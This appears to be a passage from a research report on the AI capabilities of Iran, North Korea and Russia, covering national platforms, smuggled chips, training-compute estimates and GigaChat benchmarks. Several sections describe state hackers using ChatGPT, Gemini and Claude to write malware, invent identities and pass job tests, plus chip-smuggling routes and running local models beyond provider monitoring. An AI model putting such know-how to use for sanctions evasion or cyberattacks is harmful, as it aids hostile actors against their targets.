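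Both of Rabiei's claims could be true even if the platform runs entirely on foreign models, because a copy of Llama or Qwen on a server in Tehran needs no foreign API and works without the internet. CISTC's *Iran unveils national open-source AI platform to align with global advancements*, an official account, describes the technology as entirely indigenous but adds that the platform relies on local tools and open-source software. The account mentions language models and models that also interpret images but doesn't name any of them.

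Sharif's president, Masoud Tajrishi, later said that the university had spent two years training AI models in Persian, relying entirely on domestic research because no country would share its knowledge. "Training" could mean anything from full pretraining to a few days of fine-tuning. The platform seems most likely to have used adapted foreign models, given the shortage of chips and Persian text, but no official is known to have confirmed which models it used.

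### How many chips it had

Iranian officials have announced many purchases and opening dates but not the number of chips. When Afshin first promised a data center for AI, DatacenterDynamics noted that it was unclear which chips it could use under sanctions. ANA's *Iran to Launch 3 GPU Farms to Develop AI* (2025) reports that one of his assistants announced three "GPU farms," or clusters of AI chips, in February 2025. The first was to open at a university in May.

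That spring Afshin told members of parliament that his office had spent a significant part of its resources on AI chips in the year to March 2025. He said 12 universities and nearly 20 companies had already connected to the platform, according to CISTC's *VP: Robust AI infrastructure put in place in Iran*. By August, two months after a war with Israel, the opening had slipped. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* quoted him blaming a possible slight delay on "the country's circumstances." ANA's *VP: Iran to Launch GPU Farm by October* (2025) gave early October as the date.

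Iran's AI budget gives a rough upper limit on the number of chips in the platform. Officials had talked of investing $20 billion in AI but earmarked only $115 million, The National reported, and Iranian buyers were paying three times the world price for smuggled chips. If an H100 sells for $30,000 on the world market, it would cost Iran $90,000, and $115 million would buy about 1,300 of them, with nothing left for buildings, electricity or staff. The platform probably had far fewer, unless it also drew on other budgets. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a research group in Washington, told The National that Iran could smuggle small batches of older chips but could not keep up with its Gulf neighbors. He also pointed to Iran's frequent power cuts.

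Smuggling has supplied official Iranian projects before. In 2021 the government openly celebrated its Simorgh supercomputer, whose American chips must have come through the black market, according to DatacenterDynamics. A European Union report cited by Iran International found that most of Iran's imported AI hardware came through the United Arab Emirates, with some from China, Turkey and India.

### The strike on Sharif University

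The war began on February 28, 2026, shortly before the platform's planned final release. Early on April 6, an American-Israeli strike hit Sharif University. It damaged the data center that supports the platform, according to state media reports cited in The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). The Boston Globe's *Iranians condemn strike on a top university* (2026), also citing state media, reported that the strike had targeted the university's information technology center.

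Other evidence supports the claim of heavy damage. Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran's progress, AI learning* described ruined buildings at Sharif University of Technology and reported that its website and other online services were offline. The university said in a statement that it had lost servers and research data built up over decades. It has not said how many chips the strike destroyed.

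Tajrishi believes the attackers wanted to keep Iran from developing AI. Israel said it was attacking military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. Sharif has military ties, and the European Union, Britain and Japan have sanctioned it over missile and other military work. But nobody has published evidence that this data center did such work.

Rabiei's team had prepared the platform to lose internet access but not to lose its servers. Using foreign models may make recovery easier, because the university can download Llama or Qwen again. It can't replace the weights of an unpublished Persian model unless a copy survived elsewhere. Chips are much harder to replace than foreign models, since Iran has to smuggle most of them.

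The government's own internet restrictions did further damage. Traffic fell to about 2% of its prewar level after February 28, and most Iranians were still offline weeks after the April ceasefire, according to Iran Daily's *US-Israeli war inflicts '$335m direct damage' on IT sector*. Access began to return in May, and on June 17 a communications official said internet shutdowns were over, according to the Washington Examiner's *Iranian communications official says internet blackouts are over* (2026). Officials also announced in June that they would rebuild the AI platform. No independent account of their progress is known.

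### The AI law and foreign partners

Parliament voted in October 2025 to create a National AI Organization under the president's supervision, Eghtesad Online's *Iran to launch national artificial intelligence organization* (2025) reported. On September 13, 2026, the speaker of parliament sent the complete law to President Masoud Pezeshkian to carry out, according to *إيران تقر قانونا وطنيا لتطوير الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) from Al-Alam, the state broadcaster's Arabic channel.

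The 12-article law requires the new organization to use existing funds, facilities and staff, so the law by itself provides no new money or chips. The version parliament approved in October 2025 gave the organization three months from enactment to prepare its statute, according to IMNA's *Iran Establishes Independent National Artificial Intelligence Organization Under Presidential Supervision*. If the final law kept that deadline, the statute is due around mid-December 2026.

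Another bill could harm Iranian research more than the AI law helps it. Parliament has approved prison terms of up to 30 years for academics who have unapproved contact with foreign universities, according to Times Higher Education's *Iran poised to criminalise unapproved academic collaborations* (2026). The bill would also criminalise joint research without state permission. Under these rules, the MELAC team, which included a researcher at King's College London, would have needed approval from the Ministry of Intelligence.

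The state has been looking for partners abroad, as Recorded Future (2025) predicted. In July 2026 Iran became a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed, according to PressTV's *Iran joins founding states of World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Iran is not known to have received any chips through its membership, and it can download Chinese models without being a member.

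### What Iranian state groups have used

The firmest evidence comes from companies that run closed models, because they can see what their users ask. Recorded Future collected these companies' findings in July 2026. OpenAI reported in October 2024 that CyberAv3ngers, a group linked to the Revolutionary Guard, used ChatGPT to research the controllers that run industrial machinery. Another group, Storm-0817, used it to translate LinkedIn profiles into Persian. OpenAI also found that Storm-2035, a network of fake accounts, used ChatGPT to write posts in several languages. Meta removed some of the network's accounts in early 2026, but others kept posting.

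In February 2026 Google reported that the hacking group APT42 was using Gemini to write and debug malicious tools and to research ways to exploit software flaws. The group also gave Gemini a target's biography and asked it to invent a person the target would be likely to answer. During the war, a new group called Ababil of Minab reportedly used ChatGPT to improve a script for deleting databases in an attack on Vyncs, an American vehicle-tracking service.

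Traces in malware provide weaker evidence. The security company Group-IB found emojis in the debugging messages of a program it attributed to MuddyWater, a group linked to Iran's intelligence ministry. Programmers rarely put emojis there, but language models often do. HarfangLab, a French company, found similar traces in an operation against Iranian human rights activists in January 2026. It concluded that AI had sped up the work but had not made up for the attackers' limited technical understanding. Such traces can't show whether the code came from Gemini, a downloaded copy of Qwen or another model.

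Iran also uses foreign AI systems that are not language models. Leaked company records suggest that Iranian security agencies have had access to FindFace, a Russian face-recognition program, since 2019. According to Shilov (2026), in *Chinese satellite firm used 16 Nvidia A800 GPUs to train military-spotting AI*, a Chinese company called Chang Guang used only 16 chips to train software that spots military equipment in satellite images, and later sold Iran a satellite, which Tehran used to target American bases in Saudi Arabia and Jordan.

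### What analysts expect

Much analysis of Iranian AI describes what Iran could do or probably does. In their own experiment, researchers at the security company CloudSEK showed that an AI agent could repeat CyberAv3ngers' search for exposed industrial equipment in minutes. Recorded Future considers it very likely that Iran-aligned groups used AI in a wave of fraudulent emails to Gulf countries, but it has no direct proof for the wave as a whole.

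The military claims are even less certain. Before the war, Iranian commanders often said their missiles and drones used AI. In June 2025 Ukraine recovered an Iranian-designed drone with an Nvidia AI module, but Russia had launched it. Recorded Future found no public confirmation that Iran used AI-guided weapons in its own attacks between February 28 and June 1, 2026.

Its analysts also found no Iranian state group using a downloaded open-weight language model. This is weak evidence that none does, because OpenAI and Google can inspect accounts on their own services, but nobody can monitor a model running on a private computer. Closed models are usually stronger and do not require users to own chips, which may explain why Iranian groups keep returning to them. But a downloaded model works during an internet blackout. A 30-billion-weight model compressed to four bits per weight takes up about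 15 gigabytes and can run on a single high-end gaming card, so Iran's shortage of data center chips would not prevent a hacking group from using one.

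## North Korea: small-scale research and borrowed models

No North Korean developer appears to have published the weights of a language model. Radio Free Asia's *North Korea unveils AI chatbot, but puts ideological control before innovation* (2026) describes the two most clearly reported North Korean systems that use such models. In June 2026, researchers at the State Academy of Sciences published a paper on a scaled-down version of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI design. They had trained it on Korean text and built it into a program that reads handwriting. The other system, a chatbot called Fountain of Wisdom that state television showed in November 2026, probably runs on a foreign open-weight model.

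Outsiders piece the rest together from defectors, South Korean intelligence, journal articles that describe what a laboratory tried, and state media that show what the government wants people to see. South Korea's intelligence service publishes little of its evidence. According to fnnews, it told members of parliament in October 2026 that the North had set up a body to oversee military AI, but the public learned of this only through a lawmaker's short summary.

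### Fountain of Wisdom

Kim Il Sung University's AI institute built the chatbot with Phurunhanul Trading, a Pyongyang software company, and exhibited it in October 2026. It answers science and technology questions in Korean or English and also translates. Analysts at 38 North, a Washington group that studies North Korea, examined the television footage. They thought the model was more likely American or Chinese, such as Google's Gemma or Alibaba's Qwen, than developed entirely in North Korea, according to Dunya News' *North Korea shows off AI chatbot at IT exhibition* (2026).

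박 (2026), in *INSS "북한 AI '지혜의 샘', 해외모델 개조했을 것"*, reported that the Institute for National Security Strategy (INSS), a research center tied to South Korea's intelligence service, reached the same view a week later. Neither group has had access to the weights. Morales (2026), in *North Korea shows off 'Fountain of Wisdom' AI chatbot*, quotes North Korea's own phrase, "our style generative AI model," which would fit an adapted Qwen just as well as an original model.

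The main argument for using a foreign model is that it requires less hardware. Kim Min-jung of INSS told Radio Free Asia that training from scratch typically takes tens of thousands of advanced chips, while a few older ones are enough to adapt a downloaded model. The figure of tens of thousands applies to leading models. North Korea could perhaps have made something like the Persian model IbnSina-3B, which needed only eight H100s, but that model is so unreliable on facts that one like it would be of little use to scientists.

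A notice on the screen tells users to ask only about science and technology and to avoid "socio-political" or "uncultured" questions. It also makes them responsible for any malicious use, according to the translation quoted in *North Korea Deploys Its Own AI Chatbot* (Harrison Dupré, 2026). The footage appears to show a separate program screening each question before the model receives it. Developers who started from foreign weights would have reason to add such a filter, because a model trained on the world's web pages contains a good deal of information about the Kim family that further training can't reliably remove. But cautious developers might also screen questions to a model they had trained themselves, so the filter is only weak evidence of where the model came from.

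### What the research papers show

North Korean work on AI goes back to the 1990s and includes Eunbyul, a 1998 program that plays the board game Go. The government set up an AI research institute in 2013, and many universities have added AI courses since 2018, according to 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research*.

38 North's *North Korea's International Network for Artificial Intelligence Research* measured the country's output by searching Scopus, a large database of scientific papers, for about 800 technical terms from North Korea's national standards and the index of an AI textbook. It found 161 North Korean publications from 2017 to 2023, which put the country 145th out of 160. China had about 860,000. The North Korean figure may include papers on other subjects, because some of the terms are statistical methods common outside AI. But Scopus omits North Korean journals,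 where much of the domestic work appears.

One of those journals, *Information Science*, published a study in 2022 on using reinforcement learning to train a program to fight simulated battles. The program earned rewards for winning, for the share of its artillery shells that hit the enemy, and for surviving through more of the battle. The lead author was Ri Jong Hyok. A researcher with the same name, who may be a different person, later wrote about transfer learning, which means adapting a model that somebody else has already trained. 38 North points out that this method would let North Korea adapt a foreign civilian model for military use without the original training data.

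In a November 2025 review of North Korean publications, INSS found work on recognizing faces, tracking several moving objects, synthesizing speech and identifying accents, all designed for limited computing power and small amounts of data, according to MLex's *North Korea's AI research heightens cyber risks, South Korean institute warns* (2025). INSS concluded that the regime probably has working systems of these kinds, according to a Human Rights Foundation summary. Good results in a paper don't prove that the police or army use a system. They also provide little evidence about whether North Korea can pretrain a language model, which can be thousands of times larger than a face recognizer.

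### Old gaming cards

Some of the studies in the INSS review used an Nvidia "GeForce RTX 2700," according to crypto.news. Nvidia has never sold a card by that name, and the writer almost certainly meant the RTX 2070, a gaming card from October 2018. The same article mentions a "Pyongyang Lee University," apparently a mistranslation of the Korean for "university of science," so its names are unreliable.

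The UN Security Council banned the sale of nearly all machinery and electronics to North Korea in December 2017, ten months before the RTX 2070 went on sale. Any RTX 2070 in Pyongyang therefore got there illegally. The researchers could also have run their experiments abroad.

Researchers at Kim Il Sung University used an even older card, a GTX 980 from 2014, to develop a system for reading license plates, and designed the finished system to run on ordinary processors. Daily NK, a Seoul news site that covers the North, believes the military already uses it. In June 2026 INSS reported that the North was using older Nvidia cards and Qualcomm chips for military work, surveillance and hacking, according to an NK News summary on Ground News (2026). Qualcomm's chips mostly go into phones and other small devices, which run trained models but are poorly suited to training large ones.

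The table shows estimates of how long one RTX 2070 would need for four training jobs, at 6 FLOP per weight per token. The estimates are based on the card running at a fifth of its peak of about 60 trillion operations per second, because gaming cards are less efficient at training than data center chips.

| Job | Total FLOP | Time on one RTX 2070 |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning an 8-billion-weight model on 10 million tokens | 4.8 × 10¹⁷ | 11 hours |
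| Training the smallest GPT-2 (124 million weights) on 1 billion tokens | 7.4 × 10¹⁷ | 17 hours |
| T-Tech's midtraining of T-pro 2.0 | 7.7 × 10²¹ | 20 years |
| Pretraining a 30-billion-weight model on 10 trillion tokens | 1.8 × 10²⁴ | 4,800 years |

Ten million tokens is roughly a hundred textbooks. The 8-billion-weight model would use about 4 of the card's 8 gigabytes of memory at four bits per weight, and LoRA, the method used for Persian-Phi, would train only a small set of added weights. A university department with one smuggled card could therefore adapt a downloaded model to its own subject. Pretraining a good model in a reasonable time would not be possible even with a thousand of these cards.

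Besides the shortage of chips, Yoon Hun-hee (2025), in *김정은 시대 북한의 사이버-AI 국가전략*, points to unreliable energy and to a lack of data, because the country's computer network is closed to the outside world.

### Ways around isolation

Foreign co-authors are the best-documented route. 38 North found that North Koreans had published with 45 universities and institutes in at least 12 countries. China was by far the most frequent partner, with about 70 publications, and many of these involved universities in its northeast, near the North Korean border. Much of the work with other countries had little to do with AI.

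A 2017 paper on controlling electric motors with a neural network shows how North Korean researchers form ties with scholars abroad. One of its North Korean authors had earned his doctorate at Northeastern University in China, where another author was a professor. A third author worked at the University of Detroit Mercy. In 2019, two researchers from the Pyongyang University of Science and Technology and a scholar at George Mason University's South Korean campus published a study on recognizing printed Chinese characters. Neither project involved a language model, and 38 North found no sign that the joint research had direct military uses.

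Rented computing could do more for North Korea than a few smuggled cards. 38 North warned that cloud services offer chips such as Nvidia's H100 to users anywhere, but it gave no example of North Koreans renting them. A job the size of T-Tech's midtraining, which needed about 5,400 H100-hours, would cost roughly $16,000 at $3 an hour. It would fall far below the threshold in the November 2026 US rule on remote access, though American companies are not allowed to serve North Korea at any scale.

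North Korean IT workers take remote jobs at foreign companies under false names and send much of their pay home. 38 North's *North Korea's Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains* describes a worker who interviewed with an AI organization through a recruiter in Florida. He copied the conversation's subtitles into a language model, which supplied answers to the technical questions. On the same day, about 20 other companies with AI jobs showed interest in him.

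Some of these workers have permission to steal their employers' intellectual property. 38 North suggests that the skills and files they acquire could help new units such as Research Center 227, which belongs to North Korea's military intelligence agency. This is plausible, but the Florida case comes from an investigator's unpublished notes, and no public evidence connects a particular job abroad to a North Korean model.

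### Resolution 2321 and the treaty with Russia

Security Council Resolution 2321, which the United States and China both supported in November 2016, requires states to suspend scientific and technical cooperation with people whom North Korea officially sponsors. Medical exchanges are exempt, and a UN committee can approve projects in nuclear science, aerospace and advanced manufacturing. In other fields, a government may allow a project if it decides that the work won't help North Korea's weapons programs and notifies the committee in advance.

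The resolution does not list AI among the fields that need the committee's approval. China can therefore allow a joint paper on speech recognition largely on its own judgment, and outsiders can't tell from the paper whether China notified anyone. The 2017 motor study may not have broken the rules either, since the same Chinese grants had supported a paper from before the ban.

The resolution has even less effect on open-weight models, because downloading a public file requires no cooperation. The earlier Resolution 2270 forbids supplying North Korea with anything that could strengthen its armed forces, including technology. But a company that posts weights publicly isn't supplying them to North Korea in the ordinary sense, and the Security Council has never treated publication as a violation.

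Russia weakened UN enforcement of the sanctions in March 2024, when it vetoed the renewal of the panel of experts that investigated breaches. On June 19, Vladimir Putin and Kim Jong Un signed a treaty that commits their countries to cooperate in science and technology, including AI, as NK Insider's *Overseas experts worry how North Korea might use AI* noted. North Korea can already download GigaChat, and Russia has few advanced chips to spare, so Russia could help more by training engineers or offering time in a Russian data center. Neither country has announced a joint language model.

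### Hackers and IT workers as users

In February 2025 state media showed teaching material about ChatGPT at Kim Il Sung University, according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea seen using ChatGPT in AI education* (2025). Asia Business Daily's *"DeepSeek Success Is a Defeat for the US," Says North Korea Researching ChatGPT* reported that one document was called "GPT-4 Example: Essay Writing." The university could have copied such examples from elsewhere, so they don't prove that its staff had ChatGPT accounts.

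The evidence on hackers and IT workers is much stronger. In the same month OpenAI said it had banned suspected North Korean accounts that had used its service to write false résumés and cover letters. Other workers used Anthropic's Claude to invent identities, pass coding tests and do the jobs they won, according to Fortune (2025). The Korea Daily's *Not just nukes* quotes an assessment that people who can't write basic code or professional English are now getting and keeping jobs at reputable technology companies. According to Edaily's *北 해킹조직, 악성코드 제작에도 AI 활용* (2026), state hackers also use AI to research targets and write malicious code, which lets small teams attempt more sophisticated attacks.

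Kimsuky, a North Korean state hacking group, has set up its own AI tools in addition to using accounts on foreign services. On August 9, 2026, the South Korean security company Genians published evidence that Kimsuky had installed three programs for running language models on a server it used to control its attacks. The group had also set up a searchable database of documents for a model to draw on, gathered tools for building AI agents, and stored speech-recognition models that could transcribe stolen recordings. According to *THE OFFLINE TURN*, cyberwarrior76's blog analysis of the findings, Genians recovered an operator's keystrokes, including a request for an AI system to search documents for passwords and cryptocurrency wallet keys.

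This is stronger evidence of local use than anything public about Iran's hacking groups. It also shows how investigators can learn about a model that no company monitors. Genians obtained traces from the server itself, though a more careful operator would leave fewer.

### Why a weak developer still benefits

Downloaded models suit North Korea's foreign operations unusually well. A North Korean applying for a programming job in Florida needs English and code, and developers everywhere train their models heavily on both. The Korean text used to train foreign models is mostly South Korean, so the models can also write naturally to a target in Seoul. They lack North Korean vocabulary and official doctrine, but that matters mainly inside North Korea, where the state can limit what people ask.

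These operations also need little hardware. A hacking group can search a set of stolen documents with a single copy of a model, whereas a national chatbot might have to answer thousands of people at once. One cryptocurrency theft could pay for many years of rented computing. Few North Koreans can use the internet, but one researcher or IT worker in China could download the weights and bring them home on a portable drive.

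North Korea's lack of chips still limits what it can do with open-weight models. 38 North's analysts noted that without large data centers it would struggle to deploy the most advanced ones. Running hundreds of agents at once would take many more chips. North Korean hackers can partly avoid this problem by using smaller models on stolen material and using foreign services under false names for harder work.

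## Computing power and the distance from the leading models

Russia's largest known training run used about as much computing power as the runs that produced good Chinese open-weight models, but less than a hundredth as much as the largest known American run. Iran and North Korea are not known to have attempted a comparable run. The three states' AI capabilities depend much less on their own training runs than on the best foreign model they can download and the chips they have to run it.

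### Estimating a training run

The rule of thumb used so far is usually written

C = 6ND

where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of active weights and D is the number of training tokens. The six comes from counting operations. To process a token, the model does one multiplication and one addition for each active weight, which makes two FLOP. Working out how to adjust the weights afterward takes about four more.

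YandexGPT 5 Lite has 8 billion weights, and Yandex trained it on 15.3 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15.3 × 10¹²) ≈ 7.3 × 10²³ FLOP

Sber's training runs are harder to estimate because its model cards don't give the total number of training tokens. GigaChat 3 Ultra has 36 billion active weights. The 14 trillion tokens in SourceForge's listing would mean about 3.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and the 20 trillion reported elsewhere would mean 4.3 × 10²⁴. GigaChat 3.5 Ultra has 28 billion active weights, so the same two totals would mean 2.4 × 10²⁴ and 3.4 × 10²⁴. The true figure for 3.5 may be higher, since Mitchell reports that Sber enlarged the dataset for that model.

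In November 2026 Yandex published another model that it had trained from scratch, with 80 billion weights, about 3 billion of them active. The technical report, *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026), also establishes that Yandex built its earlier Alice AI model by training Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B on several trillion more tokens. Each trillion took about 1.3 × 10²³ FLOP. The new model took about 3.3 × 10²³ FLOP in total, so Yandex may well have used more computing power to adapt Qwen than to train its own smaller model.

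The table compares these runs with American and Chinese ones. The American and Chinese figures are estimates by Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks AI development.

| Model | Country | Released | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| YaLM-100B | Russia | June 2022 | 1.8 × 10²³ |
| GigaChat-20B-A3B | Russia | December 2024 | 1.9 × 10²³ |
| YandexGPT 5 Lite | Russia | February 2025 | 7.3 × 10²³ |
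| GigaChat 3 Ultra | Russia | November 2025 | 3.0–4.3 × 10²⁴ |
| GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | Russia | July 2026 | 2.4–3.4 × 10²⁴ or more |
| AliceAI-Foundation-80B | Russia | November 2026 | 3.3 × 10²³ |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | China | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Kimi K2.5 | China | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Qwen3-Max | China | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10²⁵ |
| GPT-4 | United States | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ |
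| GPT-5 | United States | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ |
| Grok 4 | United States | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ |

Epoch AI marks its training compute estimates for Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4 as speculative. If they are roughly right, Grok 4 used 115 to 165 times as much compute as GigaChat 3 Ultra. Epoch AI finds that training compute at the frontier grows about fivefold a year, so a gap of that size is about three years' growth. Even GPT-4, from 2023, used roughly five to seven times as much compute as GigaChat 3 Ultra.

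The leading companies have probably used more computing power since then, but they haven't published figures. *Model size scaling in 2023-2031*, a LessWrong post, estimates that one recent American model took about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train. The largest recent Chinese models also took much more computing power than Russia's. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 104 billion active weights, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. Training it on even 15 trillion tokens would have taken 9.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

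Compute is a poor guide to quality, though. On Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 146 and Grok 4 scored 147, although Grok 4 took over 100 times as much computing to train. DeepSeek released its model five months later and could use better methods. Sber used about as much computing for GigaChat 3 Ultra as DeepSeek did for its model, so a shortage of computing for the final training run can't be the main reason that Sber's models are weaker.

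The formula covers only the final training run, so it leaves out test models and the generation of synthetic text. Yandex compared designs by training each one from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. If those test models were as large as the final one, training nine of them would have taken as much computing as the final run. Generating Sber's 5.5 trillion synthetic tokens with a model the size of GigaChat 3 Ultra would have taken about 4 × 10²³ FLOP, more than half of what Yandex used to train YandexGPT 5 Lite.

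### Chips in Russia

Before the 2022 invasion, Russian companies could buy Nvidia's best chips. The November 2021 edition of TOP500, a ranking of the world's supercomputers, included three Yandex machines with about 3,800 A100s between them and a Sber machine with about 800. Yandex trained YaLM-100B on 800 A100s for 65 days, using only about an eighth of the chips' peak speed. At 40% of peak, the same 800 chips could have trained YandexGPT 5 Lite in twelve weeks, so Yandex didn't need new chips for that model.

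Sber almost certainly needed new chips. GigaChat 3 Ultra would have taken about a year to train on 800 A100s. GigaChat 3.5 is clearer evidence, because Sber trained it in FP8, an 8-bit floating-point format that the A100 does not support. Nvidia's first chips with FP8 support went on sale in late 2022, after Nvidia had stopped selling to Russia. Sber must have used chips that reached Russia through other sellers, or chips in another country.

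A training run of GigaChat 3 Ultra's size would not have needed very many chips. At 40% of peak performance, 1,000 H100s could finish it in about three months. For comparison, the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a South Korean model of almost the same size, planned for about 70 days of training on 512 of Nvidia's newer B200 chips. At the same 40%, that comes to about 2.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The best public evidence of diversion comes from customs records. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company, Shreya Life Sciences, had shipped 1,111 of Dell's most advanced AI servers to Russia between April and August of that year. Each server holds eight chips, so the shipments could have contained nearly 8,900 H100s or similar chips. That many H100s in one cluster could repeat GigaChat 3 Ultra's training in ten days. In a year they could perform about 10²⁶ FLOP, far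 more than any known Russian training run has used. The servers are probably spread among many owners or used mostly for other work.

Outsiders can sometimes detect smuggling by comparing two countries' trade records. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* describes this method for China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The difference is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This comparison is harder for Russia, which stopped publishing detailed customs statistics in 2022.

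Most Russian companies use much weaker hardware than Sber. bne IntelliNews' *Russia is not even a contender in the global AI race* reports that use of AI chips in Russian clouds rose 507% in the year to the first half of 2026. But the most common chip among the companies surveyed was Nvidia's A4000, a 2021 workstation card with 16 gigabytes of memory. One A4000 can run a small language model, but GigaChat 3.5 would need about 27 of them just to hold its weights at one byte per weight.

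Russia's share of the world's AI computing power is small and probably shrinking. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the total performance of the AI supercomputers it counted and China had 15%, which leaves 10% for all other countries. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has since grown about 2.5-fold a year, so if a country only keeps its old chips running, its share of the total falls quickly.

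Russia is also short of data centers and specialists. It halted 38 data center projects worth 168.6 billion rubles in three years, according to Xpert.Digital, which cites a study by a Russian consulting firm. Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that the war, sanctions and the emigration of specialists had widened Russia's technology gap, and noted that the most successful Russian technology businesses now operate abroad. One is Nebius, the Dutch company of Yandex founder Arkady Volozh, which has a multibillion-dollar contract to supply Microsoft with AI computing.

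### Chinese chips and rented ones

Sber's chief executive, German Gref, said during Vladimir Putin's visit to China in May 2026 that he hoped to use Chinese chips for GigaChat, Reuters reported. He didn't say which chips. The most likely candidate is Huawei's Ascend 950, according to Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI*, and Sber would have to compete for it with ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

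Huawei has few chips to spare because it is short of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits next to an AI processor. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory as Huawei in 2026 and will have 11 times as much in 2028. Huawei's own data center in Inner Mongolia has computing power equal to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Huawei's data center has about nine times the capacity of all the servers in the Indian shipments, if those servers held H100s.

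Switching to Chinese chips would also require Sber to rewrite its low-level training programs, which it wrote for Nvidia hardware. In *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and badly documented, and expects even Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training. Sber could more easily use Ascend chips to run finished models, which is how Tom's Hardware understood Gref's remark.

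Sber's deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, argued in mid-2026 that bigger models are no longer worth the cost. According to an article carried by Euronext, he said that models have reached "a saturation point" in their number of parameters and that the next step is to compress them. He is right that a bank's credit-scoring system doesn't need a huge model. But his general claim is unconvincing, because Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, came out soon afterward and beat its smaller Chinese rivals. Sber's own GigaChat 4 is also larger than version 3.5.

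Renting chips abroad leaves even less public evidence. Russian companies relied on cloud computing from Amazon, Google and Microsoft before 2022, and lost access when those companies withdrew, according to Gateway House. No Russian developer is known to have said since then that it trained a large model in a foreign data center. Training one there would be practical on a fairly small scale. A cluster of about 760 H100s, just below the November 2026 US threshold for remote access, could repeat GigaChat 3 Ultra's training in about four months, though Sber would have to rent it from a company outside the United States.

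### GigaChat against DeepSeek

Sber published detailed scores for GigaChat 3.5 Ultra on its model card in July 2026. The table shows scores from nine of the card's 15 tests of the finished assistants, along with the average across all 15.

| Test | GigaChat 3.1 Ultra | GigaChat 3.5 Ultra | DeepSeek-V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 8.6 | 42.6 | 44.8 |
| Terminal-Bench 2 | 9.0 | 13.5 | 29.2 |
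| TAU2-bench (tool use) | 41.9 | 68.7 | 66.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 49.3 | 56.2 | 59.3 |
| Natural Plan (planning) | 31.6 | 27.1 | 20.4 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 31.0 | 43.7 | 45.0 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 73.6 | 75.7 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 83.0 | 86.0 | 91.4 |
| MERA (Russian) | 71.2 | 67.3 | 61.7 |
| Average of all 15 tests | 46.2 | 60.1 | 61.0 |

In SWE-bench Verified, the model has to fix 500 real problems in open-source programs by changing their code. GigaChat solved only about 11 fewer than DeepSeek. Sber's version 3.1 had solved fewer than one in ten, so the improvement was large. In Terminal-Bench 2, the model works through long tasks at a computer's command line, and DeepSeek's success rate was more than twice GigaChat's.

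The averages are close partly because of the choice of tests. Seven of the 15 measure Russian or conversation, and on those GigaChat averages 69.7 to DeepSeek's 68.3. On the other eight, which cover programming, tools, planning, instructions, knowledge and mathematics, DeepSeek leads 54.7 to 51.7.

The choice of comparison model matters more. DeepSeek had released V3.2 seven months earlier, and its V4 models were already available. Sber included the smaller V4 model, V4 Flash, in its comparison of base models, but left V4 out of its comparison of finished assistants. It also ran V3.2 without its reasoning mode. This is fair in the sense that GigaChat 3.5 has no such mode, but V3.2 users can switch reasoning on. DeepSeek reports a score of 73.1% on SWE-bench Verified for V3.2 with reasoning, though it used a different program to run the test.

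Sber's base model compares much better. It beat DeepSeek V3.2's base model on average in general knowledge (72.3 to 71.5), mathematics (78.1 to 75.1) and programming (71.9 to 65.6). It also beat V4 Flash on all three averages, though V4 Flash has less than half as many active weights. GigaChat's weakness therefore seems to come mostly from post-training, especially online reinforcement learning, which Sber adopted only with version 3.5, well after DeepSeek.

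Four months earlier, *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra*, Sber's model card, had compared version 3.1 with an even older DeepSeek, the March 2025 release of DeepSeek-V3. Version 3.1 averaged 0.676 on knowledge, mathematics and programming, against 0.648 for DeepSeek-V3. Sber's model was therefore slightly ahead of a year-old DeepSeek in March 2026 and slightly behind a seven-month-old one in July. This looks like progress, but Sber ran both comparisons. Version 3.1 also scored only 0.296 on T-Math, where T-pro, a much smaller reasoning model, had scored 0.541 eight months earlier.

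### Outside tests

Independent results for GigaChat are scarce. In June 2025 Jack Clark wrote in Import AI that Russia would not be competitive at the frontier if GigaChat was representative of its models. On HumanEval, an old programming test, Sber reported 0.378 for its open 20B model and 0.871 for its closed GigaChat 2 Max, a jump Clark called improbably large. He found the closed model's MERA score of 0.67, which put it sixth, more believable.

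The public MERA leaderboard's entry for *GigaChat 3.1 Ultra* has since listed the model in 22nd place, with a score of 0.712. Sber's score has risen, but other developers have improved faster or submitted more models. GigaChat ranked ninth on questions from the Russian school-leaving exam and 70th on questions that require combining facts from several texts.

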